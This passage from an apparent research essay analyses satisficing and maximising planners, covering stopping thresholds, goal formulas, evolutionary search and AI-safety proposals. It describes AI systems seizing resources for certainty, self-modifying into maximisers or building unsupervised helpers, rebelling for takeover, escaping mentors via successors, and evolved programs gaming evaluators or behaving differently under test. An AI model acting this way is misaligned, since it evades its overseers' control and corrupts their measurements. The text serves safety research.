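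Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, also deny that satisficing is merely a way to approximate optimising with less effort. They cite studies of foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake is below what they need, and reliable sources when it is above. Maximising average intake wouldn't explain this switch, but maximising the chance of surviving the night might well do so, so the foraging evidence doesn't rule out maximising.

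Shinriki and colleagues also make the reverse reduction, describing maximising as a special case of satisficing. If an agent's aspiration lies between the expected rewards of its best and second-best options, only the best option meets it. Since each can be described as a form of the other, we can't conclude much from which label a planner is given.

Two planners with the same threshold can behave differently when the cost of search changes. Suppose one planner calculated its threshold of 0.8 from the cost of search, while a designer set the other's threshold to 0.8. They behave identically while examining each plan costs 0.02. If that cost falls to 0.0002, the first planner raises its threshold to 0.98 and the second still stops at 0.8.

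### Plans that are easier to find than to prove optimal

For some problems, a planner can find a plan that works but can't realistically find the best one, or can't tell that it has. This is common in classical planning, a branch of computer science in which the planner receives a description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a known effect and a cost, and a valid plan is any sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

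A planner needs to find only one sequence of actions that reaches the goal to solve the problem. To prove that a plan with a cost of 50 is optimal, it must also rule out every plan with a lower cost, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. For example, many people learn a method that solves any scrambled Rubik's Cube, but it usually takes far more turns than necessary, and finding the shortest solution is much harder.

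The International Planning Competition, where researchers test their planners on common problems, has had separate tracks for optimal and satisficing planners since 2004. As Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, an optimal planner guarantees a plan of minimum cost and a satisficing planner does not. In 2023, planners in both tracks had 30 minutes for each task. An optimal planner scored 1 if it solved the task optimally and 0 otherwise. A satisficing planner that found a plan received the quality ratio

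*C*\*/*C*,

where *C* is the cost of the cheapest plan it found and *C*\* is the cost of a reference plan, which was optimal for most tasks. If the reference plan cost 40 and the planner's best plan cost 50, the planner scored 0.8.

The 2008 rules in ICAPS's *Evaluation schema* used a similar ratio. The organisers expected the satisficing tasks to be larger than the optimal ones, although both came from the same domains, or families of problems. In the optimal track, a planner could lose all its points for a domain if it produced a single non-optimal plan, but ICAPS said the organisers would try to give entrants a chance to fix the bug behind it.

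How much easier it is to find a suboptimal plan than an optimal one depends on the domain. One domain in the 2023 International Planning Competition involved fitting quantum circuits onto real hardware. Taitler and colleagues report that its tasks seemed relatively easy to solve suboptimally, while optimal or near-optimal solutions remained challenging. In another domain, based on the logic puzzle Slitherlink, every valid plan is optimal (Fišer and Pommerening, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*, 2023), so a planner gains nothing by being willing to accept a worse one.

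The competition's use of "satisficing" is misleading for anyone interested in limited optimisation. A planner gets some credit for any valid plan, but it gets more for a better one and there is no penalty for using the full 30 minutes. The best strategy is to keep looking for better plans until time runs out, which makes the planner a maximiser with a limited search. The agile track, added in 2014, is closer to Simon's idea because it scores planners only on how quickly they find a valid plan.

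### A limited amount of time

Searching can be costly even when there is no fee, because a worker who turns down a job to keep searching gives up the wage in the meantime. In *Notes on Simple Job Search Models*, Border derives the wage at which the cost of searching once more equals the expected benefit.

*Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess, 2026) studies a searcher with a fixed number of periods, *t*. In each period the searcher tries a strategy at random and receives its reward. Once a reward reaches a threshold *T*, the searcher keeps that strategy for the remaining periods. The aim is to maximise the total reward.

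A searcher that accepts anything gets the average reward, because it keeps whatever strategy it happens to draw first. A searcher that accepts nothing also gets the average, because it draws a new strategy every period. To see what happens in between, let *p* be the chance that a strategy reaches *T*, let *L* be the average reward of strategies below *T*, and let *H* be the average reward of those at or above it. In their model the expected total is

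Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> [*kL* + (*t* − *k*)*H*],

where *k* is the number of periods spent on strategies that fall short. Raising *T* increases *H*, but it also makes *p* smaller, so the searcher spends longer on poor strategies and has less time to benefit from a good one.

Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold is finite and strictly above the mean reward. Their proof covers normally distributed rewards that are independent from one period to the next, with more than one period to search. The two-period case shows why the threshold shouldn't be below the mean. A searcher that rejects its first strategy can expect the mean reward in the second period, so it shouldn't keep a first strategy with a lower reward.

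With 100 periods, the best threshold is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, which roughly one strategy in eighteen reaches. The best threshold rises with the number of periods. Setting it too high does more harm than setting it too low by the same amount, so a searcher that is unsure of the distribution has some reason to aim lower. A fee for each new strategy lowers the best threshold, but not below the mean unless the fee is so high that searching isn't worthwhile.

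The model uses one threshold for the whole search. A planner that could revise its threshold would lower it as the deadline approached, because with two periods left any better-than-average strategy is worth keeping. Landgren and colleagues regard satisficing as a behavioural heuristic and distinguish it from their own threshold, which they optimise. Their searcher is therefore another maximiser that stops at a good-enough option.

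A related result comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and learns their rewards by trying them. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers a case with infinitely many actions. Each action has its own fixed reward, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given what the agent has learned. This works badly here because some untried action is always better than anything the agent has found. The agent therefore tries a new action every time, and its reward averages 0.5. Russo and Van Roy's alternative settles on the first action whose reward is at least 1 − ε, which takes about 1/ε tries to find.

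The comparison between the algorithms uses *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's rewards fall short of the best possible. Later shortfalls count for less, shrinking by a factor of α with each period of delay. Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 1/(2(1 − α)). If the satisficing version sets ε to √(1 − α), its expected regret is at most 1/√(1 − α).

When α is 0.99, the agent accepts the first reward of at least 0.9. Its expected regret is then at most 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. When α is 0.9999, later rewards carry more weight, so the agent waits for a reward of at least 0.99. Its expected regret is then at most 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling.

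An agent also needs a threshold it can reach. Shinriki and colleagues simulated a satisficing rule choosing among eight options that paid out with different probabilities, and set the threshold at a 100% success rate. The rule never settled on an option, and its regret grew at a steady rate. Lowering the threshold in response to the results reduced the regret.

### What happens when search gets cheaper

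A threshold that depends on the cost of search rises as that cost falls. In the uniform example *z* is 1 − √(2*c*), so it approaches 1 as *c* approaches zero. More time also raises the threshold in Landgren and colleagues' model, where a searcher with unlimited time can be arbitrarily ambitious. A designer would want this if the scores were accurate.

Faulty scores can make the planner's choices worse. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, very high scores are mostly error. A planner that mistakes these scores for true values would calculate the following thresholds.

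| Cost of one look | Threshold | Average number of looks | Average true value of the accepted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.016 | 6 | 180 | 0.5 |
| 0.0014 | 20 | 7,200 | 0.15 |

Reducing the effort of search by a factor of a hundred lowers the average true value of the accepted plan from 0.9 to 0.15. The planner uses the optimal stopping rule each time, but the scores become less informative as they get higher. A threshold based on search effort therefore gives no lasting protection against over-optimisation, because faster computers and better search algorithms will raise it.

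A planner that knew the distribution of its errors could avoid this by converting each score into an expected true value before deciding whether to stop. In this example, it would then never hold out for scores much above 3, however little effort search took. A designer could also fix the threshold at 2 and keep the average at 0.9. But both remedies require knowing roughly where the score stops predicting true value well, and that can't be inferred from how much effort search takes.

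## Writing the threshold into the goal

A threshold that is part of the goal doesn't rise when search takes less compute. If nine paperclips are enough, they are still enough on a faster computer. But a designer can write "enough" as a formula in several ways, and these lead to different plans when outcomes are uncertain.

### Four formulas for nine paperclips

Writers on AI safety often use paperclips as an example because nobody wants an unlimited number of them. Let *U* be the number of paperclips a plan produces, and let E[*U*] be its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With a target of nine, the goal could take any of these forms:

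- *Expectation threshold:* accept any plan for which E[*U*] is at least 9.
- *Capped count:* choose the plan with the highest E[min(*U*, 9)], so that clips after the ninth count for nothing.
- *Probability of success:* choose the plan with the highest chance that *U* is at least 9.
- *Band:* choose the plan with the highest chance that *U* falls between 8 and 11, so that too many clips are as bad as too few.

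| Plan | E[*U*] | E[min(*U*, 9)] | Chance of at least 9 | Chance of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten clips with a 90% chance, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Eight clips for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine clips with a 50% chance, otherwise none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A million clips for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10<sup>101</sup> clips with a chance of 10<sup>−100</sup>, otherwise none | 10 | 9 × 10<sup>−100</sup> | 10<sup>−100</sup> | 0 |

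The gamble in the last row comes from a comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong. The gamble will almost certainly produce nothing, but its expected value is ten clips, so it meets the expectation threshold. Under the other three formulas, nine clips for certain is the better choice. The capped count values the enormous prize at only nine clips, so a tiny chance of winning it is worth almost nothing.

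The commenter attributed the difference to when the averaging happens. With an expectation threshold, outcomes are averaged first and the average is then compared with the target, while a capped count limits each outcome to nine before averaging. Kwa and colleagues' construction exploits the same weakness of uncapped averages, using rare but enormous scores.

The capped count and the probability of success rank near misses differently. If no plan guarantees nine clips, a planner with a capped count prefers a guaranteed eight to a coin toss for nine. A planner that maximises its probability of success prefers the coin toss, because eight clips are worth no more to it than none.

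### What the expectation threshold leaves open

Four of the six plans in the table satisfy the expectation threshold, including the gamble and the million clips, and the formula doesn't rank any of them above the others. It also doesn't require a satisficer to do the minimum needed to reach its goal or to disturb the world as little as possible, though Armstrong observes in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) that many people picture a satisficer this way.

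A commenter on that post proposed a fuller definition, which also specifies the order in which the satisficer considers plans. A "well-behaved" satisficer would start with the plans that take the least effort and have the fewest harmful side effects. If it had to control the light in a room, it would consider adjusting the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later. It would almost certainly never get as far as considering a mission to destroy the sun.

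This definition matches the intuitive picture better, but it depends on a measure of effort and side effects that may be faulty. A planner that followed the order exactly would choose the acceptable plan that scored lowest on that measure, so it could end up exploiting any flaw in the measure. *Mild optimization*, a LessWrong reference page, warns that an agent trying as hard as possible to minimise its impact might have its own problems. The commenter suggested, mainly to save computation, an order that only generally runs from less effort to more. Another commenter worried that making ten paperclips might take almost as much effort as making ten paperclips and killing everyone.

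Armstrong lists some features that a proper satisficer should have. It would give little help to a maximiser with the same goal and little resistance to an agent with the opposite goal. Its existence would also make little difference to how well agents with other goals could expect to do. These are useful tests of a finished design, but they don't show how to build one.

### The pursuit of certainty

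A planner whose score is capped at nine paperclips gains nothing from a tenth in itself, but it is still a maximiser. Once it has apparently made nine, it can raise its expected score further by making it more likely that there really are nine. The same is true of a planner that maximises its probability of success.

*Mild optimization* describes an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always raises the chance slightly, the system has a reason to use all it can get. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. The agent always gains more by becoming surer that it has made them than by stopping.

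Suppose a planner has made nine clips, assigns a 0.1% chance to having miscounted, and can halve that chance with each recount. The first recount raises its probability of success by 0.0005, and the tenth raises it by slightly less than 0.000001. These gains never reach zero, so the planner never stops if its goal has no penalty for recounting. If the goal subtracts 0.000001 for each recount, the planner stops after nine recounts.

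Penalising effort therefore works in this example, but the penalty has to count every resource that checking uses. If it counts the planner's electricity but not the staff time diverted from other work, staff time becomes an omitted attribute of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

A deadline helps in a different way. If *U* is the number of clips in a box at noon tomorrow, the planner has no reason to guard the box next year. The reading-group guide suggests that short time horizons should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable to an agent. But a deadline doesn't limit what a very capable planner might do before then.

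The band has the same problem, and it also gives the planner a reason to guard against making too many clips. When someone suggested penalising surplus clips, a commenter under Armstrong's 2011 post pointed out that the planner might take over the universe to build better ways of checking that there were exactly nine and of preventing itself from accidentally making another.

Becoming more certain may not always require more resources, though. Another commenter on the post argued that an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition and might fail, so a modest request could be more likely to succeed. This seems right for a weak planner. If the chance of a miscount is already one in a billion, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of provoking someone to smash the box makes success less likely. But a planner that can overcome opposition more easily has less reason to avoid provoking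 it.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong defined his satisficer by a threshold on the expected number of paperclips, partly so that it would not keep recounting them. If the threshold is nine, the satisficer meets it once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because the expected total is then nine. He argues that such a planner could still become a maximiser if it can change its own program.

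The argument starts with a maximiser of *U* and an otherwise identical satisficer. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one. If both can work out the best decision without using any resources, the maximiser's expected total of *U* is at least as high as the satisficer's, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser.

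Suppose the satisficer has a strategy that would reach its target. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser, which would carry out that strategy or find a better one. By the comparison above, the maximiser would also reach the target, so becoming one is an acceptable plan.

The argument so far shows only that the satisficer may become a maximiser. Armstrong adds that this might be the easier way to reach the target, since the original strategy might be complicated and the self-modification simple, especially for a planner that already improves its own code. He concludes that, without very well designed rules against this, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

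This conclusion seems too strong, because it depends on which plans the satisficer considers first. If the satisficer first thinks of buying a box of paperclips, it has an acceptable plan and no need to rewrite itself. But the argument shows that an expectation threshold gives a planner no reason to remain a satisficer.

A maximiser may have a reason to remain one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers an agent that foresees how changing itself would affect its future actions, and judges the results by its present goal. If its initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by that goal. An agent that instead judges the future by whatever goal it will have at the time tries to adopt a goal that rates every situation as perfect.

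The commenter BruceyB described a case where a satisficer must become a maximiser to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse them and take ten instead.

As a satisficer, Sally will accept the nine clips if she wins, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2, or 8.5. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, giving her an expected total of (8 + 10)/2, or 9. She can therefore reach her target only by rewriting herself as a maximiser before the toss.

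Sally has this problem because she applies the threshold again at each step. A planner that chose a whole policy before the toss could plan to refuse the nine clips and take the ten, without changing its program. Armstrong responds that such a planner would often behave like a maximiser anyway. It does in this game, but only because the target of 9 is also the highest expected total available. If the host offered 20 clips to anyone who refused ten, the planner could still reach its target by taking the ten, for an expected total of 9, while a maximiser would refuse the ten and expect 14.

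### Replies to the argument

Sally's reason for becoming a maximiser disappears under the other formulas. With a capped count, her expected score is 8.5 whether she accepts the nine clips or holds out for ten. Her probability of getting at least nine clips is one half either way.

A planner with a capped count could have a reason not to become a maximiser of *U*. The maximiser would choose the 10<sup>−100</sup> gamble over nine clips for certain, though the gamble is almost worthless by the capped count. Armstrong accepted that such a planner wouldn't become a maximiser of *U*, but replied that it is already a maximiser, but of a bounded utility function. Both sides are right, because his argument applies only to the expectation threshold, and using a capped count is already a form of maximising.

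Another reply is that the planner is more likely to build a maximiser than to become one. One commenter argued that an easy way to reach a target is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The planner may stop at its target, but the helper can carry on unsupervised. Another commenter pointed out that a machine that copies itself and makes paperclips would be extremely dangerous even if it weren't a maximiser.

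This seems to be the more serious problem, since a ban on self-modification wouldn't prevent it. A capped count doesn't reliably prevent it either, because a helper that is sure to make the first nine clips can make a million more without lowering the planner's score.

*Mild optimization* notes that a planner's own reasoning also has many steps where taking the highest-ranking option is as easy as taking a random good one. It describes satisficing as "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer can approve of building either another satisficer or a maximiser.

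### An upper limit on the expected value

An expectation threshold allows maximising because it sets no upper limit on a plan's expected value. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong adds an upper limit, so E[*U*] has to fall within a range. This design, the *doubly bounded satisficer*, differs from the earlier band by limiting the average outcome instead of the actual one. If Sally needed an expected total between 8.25 and 8.75, she would accept the nine clips but wouldn't turn herself into a maximiser, because the maximiser's expected total of 9 would be too high.

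Armstrong shows that this design can lead to choices no maximiser would make. An agent has three options, worth 0, 5 and 10, and must keep its expected value between 4 and 6. One option disappears at random, and the agent chooses between the remaining two. Always choosing the larger gives an average of about 8.3, and always choosing the smaller gives about 1.7, so neither policy keeps the agent within its range.

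If the agent decides in advance what to choose from each pair, only two sets of choices keep the average within the limits. One is to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The other reverses all three choices. Both average exactly 5, but they are circular, so no ranking of the options could produce them. The agent can also stay within the limits by choosing at random.

So a planner can have a goal that maximising would fail to meet, but its plans can still be extreme. The gamble on 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it satisfies a planner that needs an expected value between 8 and 11. Armstrong acknowledges that the planner can also combine an extreme policy with deliberate inefficiency. For example, it could take over a factory to make 900 clips with a probability of 1%, and otherwise do nothing, which gives an expected total of nine. Any design that only requires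 a target value in expectation has this problem.

The planner can also have a reason to avoid information. A commenter on the post imagines an agent that wants its confidence in a claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. If a video would settle the question, the agent does better not to watch it. Similarly, a doubly bounded satisficer might refuse to count its clips, whereas a planner that maximises its chance of having nine might count them forever. Armstrong notes that the satisficer has no reason to avoid information if it can change itself beforehand, since it could arrange to ignore what it learns.

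### Little to gain and much to lose

A goal that levels off makes a planner reluctant to gamble, and two proposals from 2026 use this as a safeguard. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to value additional resources less as they acquire more. Their ideal formula for the value of wealth *w*, measured in dollars, is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−*αw*</sup>,

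where a larger *α* makes the value level off sooner. Like the capped count, it has an upper limit, but it approaches that limit gradually.

Suppose *α* is 0.01 and a system estimates that it has a 50% chance of taking over the world and that there is a 51% chance people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. A promised payment of about $394 would be enough to make it cooperate, however much the world is worth, because *u* can never exceed 1.

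Too much risk aversion causes a different kind of bad behaviour. With *α* at 0.1, the system would rather have a 99% chance of stealing $10 than a 51% chance of receiving $394. Thornley and MacAskill also accept that their proposal wouldn't restrain a system that was almost certain its rebellion would succeed, since rebelling would then be the safer choice. They think deals with less powerful systems could still be very useful.

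*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) discourages unfamiliar actions by making the agent believe that a large loss is possible. The rewards the agent learns from always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that they could be as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After the agent has received good rewards for a long time, it believes an unfamiliar action could raise its rewards only a little but could lower them a great deal.

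For example, let *L* be 999. The agent expects an average reward of 0.9 if it carries on as usual, and a new scheme might raise this to 1. If the scheme has a probability *p* of reducing the agent's reward to −999 forever, the expected value of trying it is 1 − 1,000*p*. The agent will try the scheme only if *p* is less than one in 10,000.

Most of the time, the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value. If that value falls to −1 or below, a fixed rule hands control to a mentor, which can be a human operator or a trusted AI policy. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, this one determines when the agent has to stop choosing for itself. Mentors also take control at random times, so that the agent can learn from strategies it wouldn't have tried on its own.

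Ebtekar and Cohen prove one theorem about the agent's performance and another about its safety. Under the performance theorem, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. Its expected value can fall short of the best mentor's, but the sum of the squared shortfalls over the first *T* steps grows no faster than about *T*<sup>2/3</sup> ln *T*, so the average shortfall shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the agent starts by giving the true environment nonzero probability, that rewards are never negative, and that each mentor in the comparison has a large enough chance of selection.

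This could take a very long time. In the theorem, mentors take control less often as time passes, but for longer each time. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before it, mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

The safety theorem requires the agent to consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. For any event that has never happened, one of these environments matches everything the agent has observed so far but yields −*L* forever once the event occurs. The agent's experience therefore can't count against this environment.

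The weight of such an environment depends on how long a program it takes to recognise the event. If the shortest one has *K* bits, the theorem implies that the agent will never cause the event before a mentor does, provided that

*L* ≥ 2<sup>*K* + *C*</sup>,

where *C* is a constant that is the same for every event. This is an attractive result because, unlike a penalty for broken vases, it doesn't require anyone to list the events in advance. It covers every event that is simple enough to recognise.

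But the mentors must be able to avoid the harmful event, even when they take over in a situation the agent has created. The event must also be recognisable from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards. Each extra bit needed to recognise it doubles the required *L*, so an event that takes 100 bits needs an *L* of at least 10<sup>30</sup>, before allowing for *C*. One term in the performance bound grows with the cube of *L*, so protecting against more complicated events weakens the guarantee that the agent will be useful.

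No computer could run this agent exactly, because it has to consider every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, and say that experiments are needed to test whether it can be both safe and useful enough for real tasks. The agent also can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the rule that prevents new disasters can also prevent achievements that its mentors aren't capable of.

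Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor that lacks the handcuffs and that a mentor might not be able to stop. Their safety theorem should rule this out if launching another agent is simple enough to recognise and no mentor has ever done it. But the guarantee weakens with each launch, even when a mentor launches a harmless helper.

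## How an evolutionary algorithm finds a plan above a threshold

A goal formula determines which plans are acceptable. Many plans usually qualify, so the one a planner chooses depends on how it searches. Evolutionary algorithms are popular when nobody knows how to construct a good plan directly. They vary candidate plans at random, keep the better-scoring ones and repeat.

### The steps of the algorithm

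The algorithm needs an encoding, which is a way to write down a plan so that its parts are easy to change one at a time. For the depot's van, this could be an ordered list of stops. Another planner might use a string of bits, each recording whether the plan includes a particular action.

Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, set out the standard steps. The algorithm creates a *population* of candidates and gives each a score, known in this field as its *fitness*. It then repeats a cycle:

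1. *Selection* chooses parents from the population, favouring those with better scores.
2. *Crossover* combines parts of the parents. For the van, a new route might keep a run of stops from one parent and visit the rest in the other parent's order.
3. *Mutation* makes small random changes, such as swapping two stops.
4. The evaluator scores the offspring, and *replacement* decides which plans form the next generation.

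In Murray and colleagues' outline, the algorithm repeats the cycle for a fixed number of generations and returns the best plan it has found. A satisficing version returns the first plan that reaches the threshold. In *Fixed-Target Runtime Analysis*, Buzdalov, Doerr and colleagues (2020) study how many evaluations this takes. They point out that an evolutionary algorithm can stop at almost any moment and still provide a solution, so a threshold is easy to add.

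The satisficing version runs the same search as the maximising version but stops when it finds a plan that scores above the threshold. If both start with the same population and use the same random numbers, they generate the same plans in the same order until the satisficer stops. The maximiser therefore also generates the plan that the satisficer returns, but it keeps searching for plans with higher scores.

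### What sets the strength of selection

One common way to choose parents is a tournament, in which the algorithm picks a few plans at random and makes the best one a parent. With tournaments of two, a parent comes from the bottom half of the population only when both plans do, which happens a quarter of the time. With tournaments of ten, all ten plans have to come from the bottom half, which happens about one time in a thousand.

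Larger tournaments also let a single high-scoring plan take over the population faster. Suppose one plan in a population of 100 scores far above the rest, and each generation consists of unaltered copies of the tournament winners. On average, its copies make up most of the population after seven generations with tournaments of two, but after only two generations with tournaments of ten. A faster takeover is useful if the plan is good, but harmful if its high score is an error.

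The number of survivors also matters. Murray and colleagues keep the best 10 of 20 candidates in each generation, which is much less strict than keeping the best 10 of 100.

They control the choice of parents with a *temperature*, *T*. Their candidates are programs that produce plans, scored by average plan length, *f*, where shorter is better. The chance of choosing a candidate is proportional to

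e<sup>−*f*/*T*</sup>.

*T* falls from 50 to 10 as each generation fills up. When *T* is 50, a program that averages 20 actions is about 1.2 times as likely to become a parent as one that averages 30. When it is 10, the first program is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm therefore explores more widely at the start of each generation and concentrates on the best programs towards the end.

For a satisficer, stronger selection mostly changes how quickly the search reaches the threshold. It doesn't change the score that a plan needs.

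### A plan of a hundred bits

A simple example shows how much optimisation reaching a threshold can involve. Let each plan be a string of 100 bits, scored by its number of ones. The algorithm keeps a single plan, which starts as a random string with 50 ones. At each step it copies the plan, flips each bit of the copy with a probability of 1/100, and replaces the plan with the copy if the copy scores at least as high.

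The chance that a copy flips one particular bit and no others is

*q* = (1/100) × (99/100)<sup>99</sup> ≈ 0.0037.

If the plan has *z* zeros left, the chance of gaining a one this way is *zq*, so the wait for the next improvement averages at most 1/(*zq*) evaluations. That is about 5 evaluations with 50 zeros left, 27 with ten left and 270 with one left. Adding up these waits gives the standard bound. To get from 50 ones to 90, the search needs at most

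(1/*q*) × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/11) ≈ 425

evaluations on average. Continuing the sum down to the last zero gives about 1,217 evaluations for the perfect plan, so the last ten ones take nearly twice as long as the first forty gained.

The bound is somewhat too high because it leaves out copies that improve by flipping several bits. Buzdalov and colleagues compared it with exact values for random starting plans of 100,000 bits. The bound was always less than 1.8 times the exact value, and less than 1.5 times for targets above about 81.5% ones. *When Switching Algorithms Helps* (2026) explains that tight bounds are hard to derive partly because the search can overshoot its target, for example by jumping from 89 ones to 91.

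Ninety ones out of a possible 100 is a demanding target. A random string reaches it with a probability of only about 1.5 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, so the plan represents about 56 bits of optimisation pressure. Drawing strings at random would take about 65 million billion attempts to reach it. The best of 425 random strings would typically have only about 65 ones, which represents roughly 9 bits of pressure.

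The evolutionary search does much better than random sampling because it builds each improvement on the last. This also makes the number of evaluations a poor guide to optimisation pressure. A designer who allowed only a few hundred evaluations might think the pressure was low, even though the search can reach plans that random sampling would almost never find.

### Adding a hidden harm

Suppose ten of the 100 bits, unknown to the designer, cause serious harm if all ten are ones. This is an illustration, and the harm has no effect on the score. The search treats every position alike, so when it stops with *t* ones, every arrangement of those ones is equally likely. The chance that all ten hidden bits are ones is

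(*t*/100) × ((*t* − 1)/99) × … × ((*t* − 9)/91).

| Ones in the plan | Evaluations needed, at most | Pressure in bits | Chance that all ten hidden bits are ones | Average number of hidden bits that are ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.06% | 5 |
| 70 | 136 | 14.6 | 2.3% | 7 |
| 90 | 425 | 55.9 | 33% | 9 |
| 100 | 1,217 | 100 | 100% | 10 |

The maximiser always causes the harm, while a satisficer with a threshold of 90 causes it a third of the time. If the harm cancels out 100 points of score, average true value peaks at about 71, when the plan has 78 ones, and falls to 57 at 90 ones and zero at 100. A threshold of 90 is therefore still higher than the best stopping point.

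If each of the ten bits in the illustration instead does harm on its own, the average harm rises steadily with the score, as the last column of the table shows. The threshold of 90 makes the search about two-thirds shorter than the maximiser's, but reduces the average harm only from ten units to nine.

If each harmful bit costs 20 points, the average true value is −50 for the starting plan, −90 at the threshold and −100 at the maximum. The satisficer does better than the maximiser, but it would have done far better by keeping its starting plan. If each harmful bit costs only 5 points, true value rises from the starting plan to the maximum, and the maximiser does best.

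One acceptable plan is harmless: it has zeros in the ten harmful positions and ones in the other 90, just enough to meet the threshold. But there are about 19 trillion acceptable plans, and the score gives this one no advantage over the others. The threshold shortens the search but does not steer it away from harmful plans.

### Evolved exploits

In these illustrations, harm becomes more common as the score rises. Real evaluators can also have flaws that let a bad plan reach a high score more easily than a good one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, many about flaws of this kind. The collection is a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

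Several of the exploits would have passed any threshold. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and its score is the number of tests the repaired software passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The program sorted nothing, yet it passed every test, which is a natural definition of "good enough" for a repair.

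In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and to other programs.

An exploit can also be the first acceptable plan. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software that would bring aircraft to a smooth stop on an aircraft carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately. The software applied forces so large that the number in the simulator overflowed to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle landing. A satisficer would have stopped and accepted this software. Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than achieving the intended result. In such cases, stopping early may only make the exploit a more likely result.

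A threshold is more likely to avoid an exploit that scores far above any legitimate solution. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and one version of his score measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures evolved into long poles with heavy heads. These toppled over and swung their feet into the air, scoring nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers. A threshold near the height of a real jump might have accepted a creature that jumped, if the search found one before it found a pole. A target band with an upper limit would have rejected the poles.

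But an upper limit can fail too. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs, which were always the same.

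Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Programs evolved that performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors. The cap was hard to enforce because the test limited only the measured rate, and programs that copied faster outside the test still left more descendants.

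Exploits also occur in physical hardware. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Some of the evolved circuits produced this output by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. They produced the right output only because of laboratory equipment that wasn't part of the design.

### Searches that don't simply climb

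A score can also lead the search in the wrong direction. A robot in a maze, scored by how close it finishes to the exit, may end up in a dead end right beside the exit. To reach the exit, it would have to move further away for a while, and selection removes the robots that do. Researchers call a score like this *deceptive*.

*Novelty search*, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, selects for unusual behaviour instead of high scores. A plan's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and that of its *k* nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier plans. In the maze, a plan's behaviour is the place where the robot finishes, so the search favours robots that finish somewhere new. In experiments published in 2011, novelty search solved a difficult maze in 39 of 40 runs, while selecting robots by how close they finished to the exit solved it in 3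 of 40.

Novelty search uses the score only to check whether a plan meets the threshold, at which point the search stops. The score doesn't affect which plans become parents, so there is no steady pressure towards high scores. A plan could still receive a falsely high score, because an evaluator may be least reliable on unusual plans. The method also needs a fairly small range of behaviours. If every different bit string counted as a new behaviour, novelty search would practically never find one with 90 ones.

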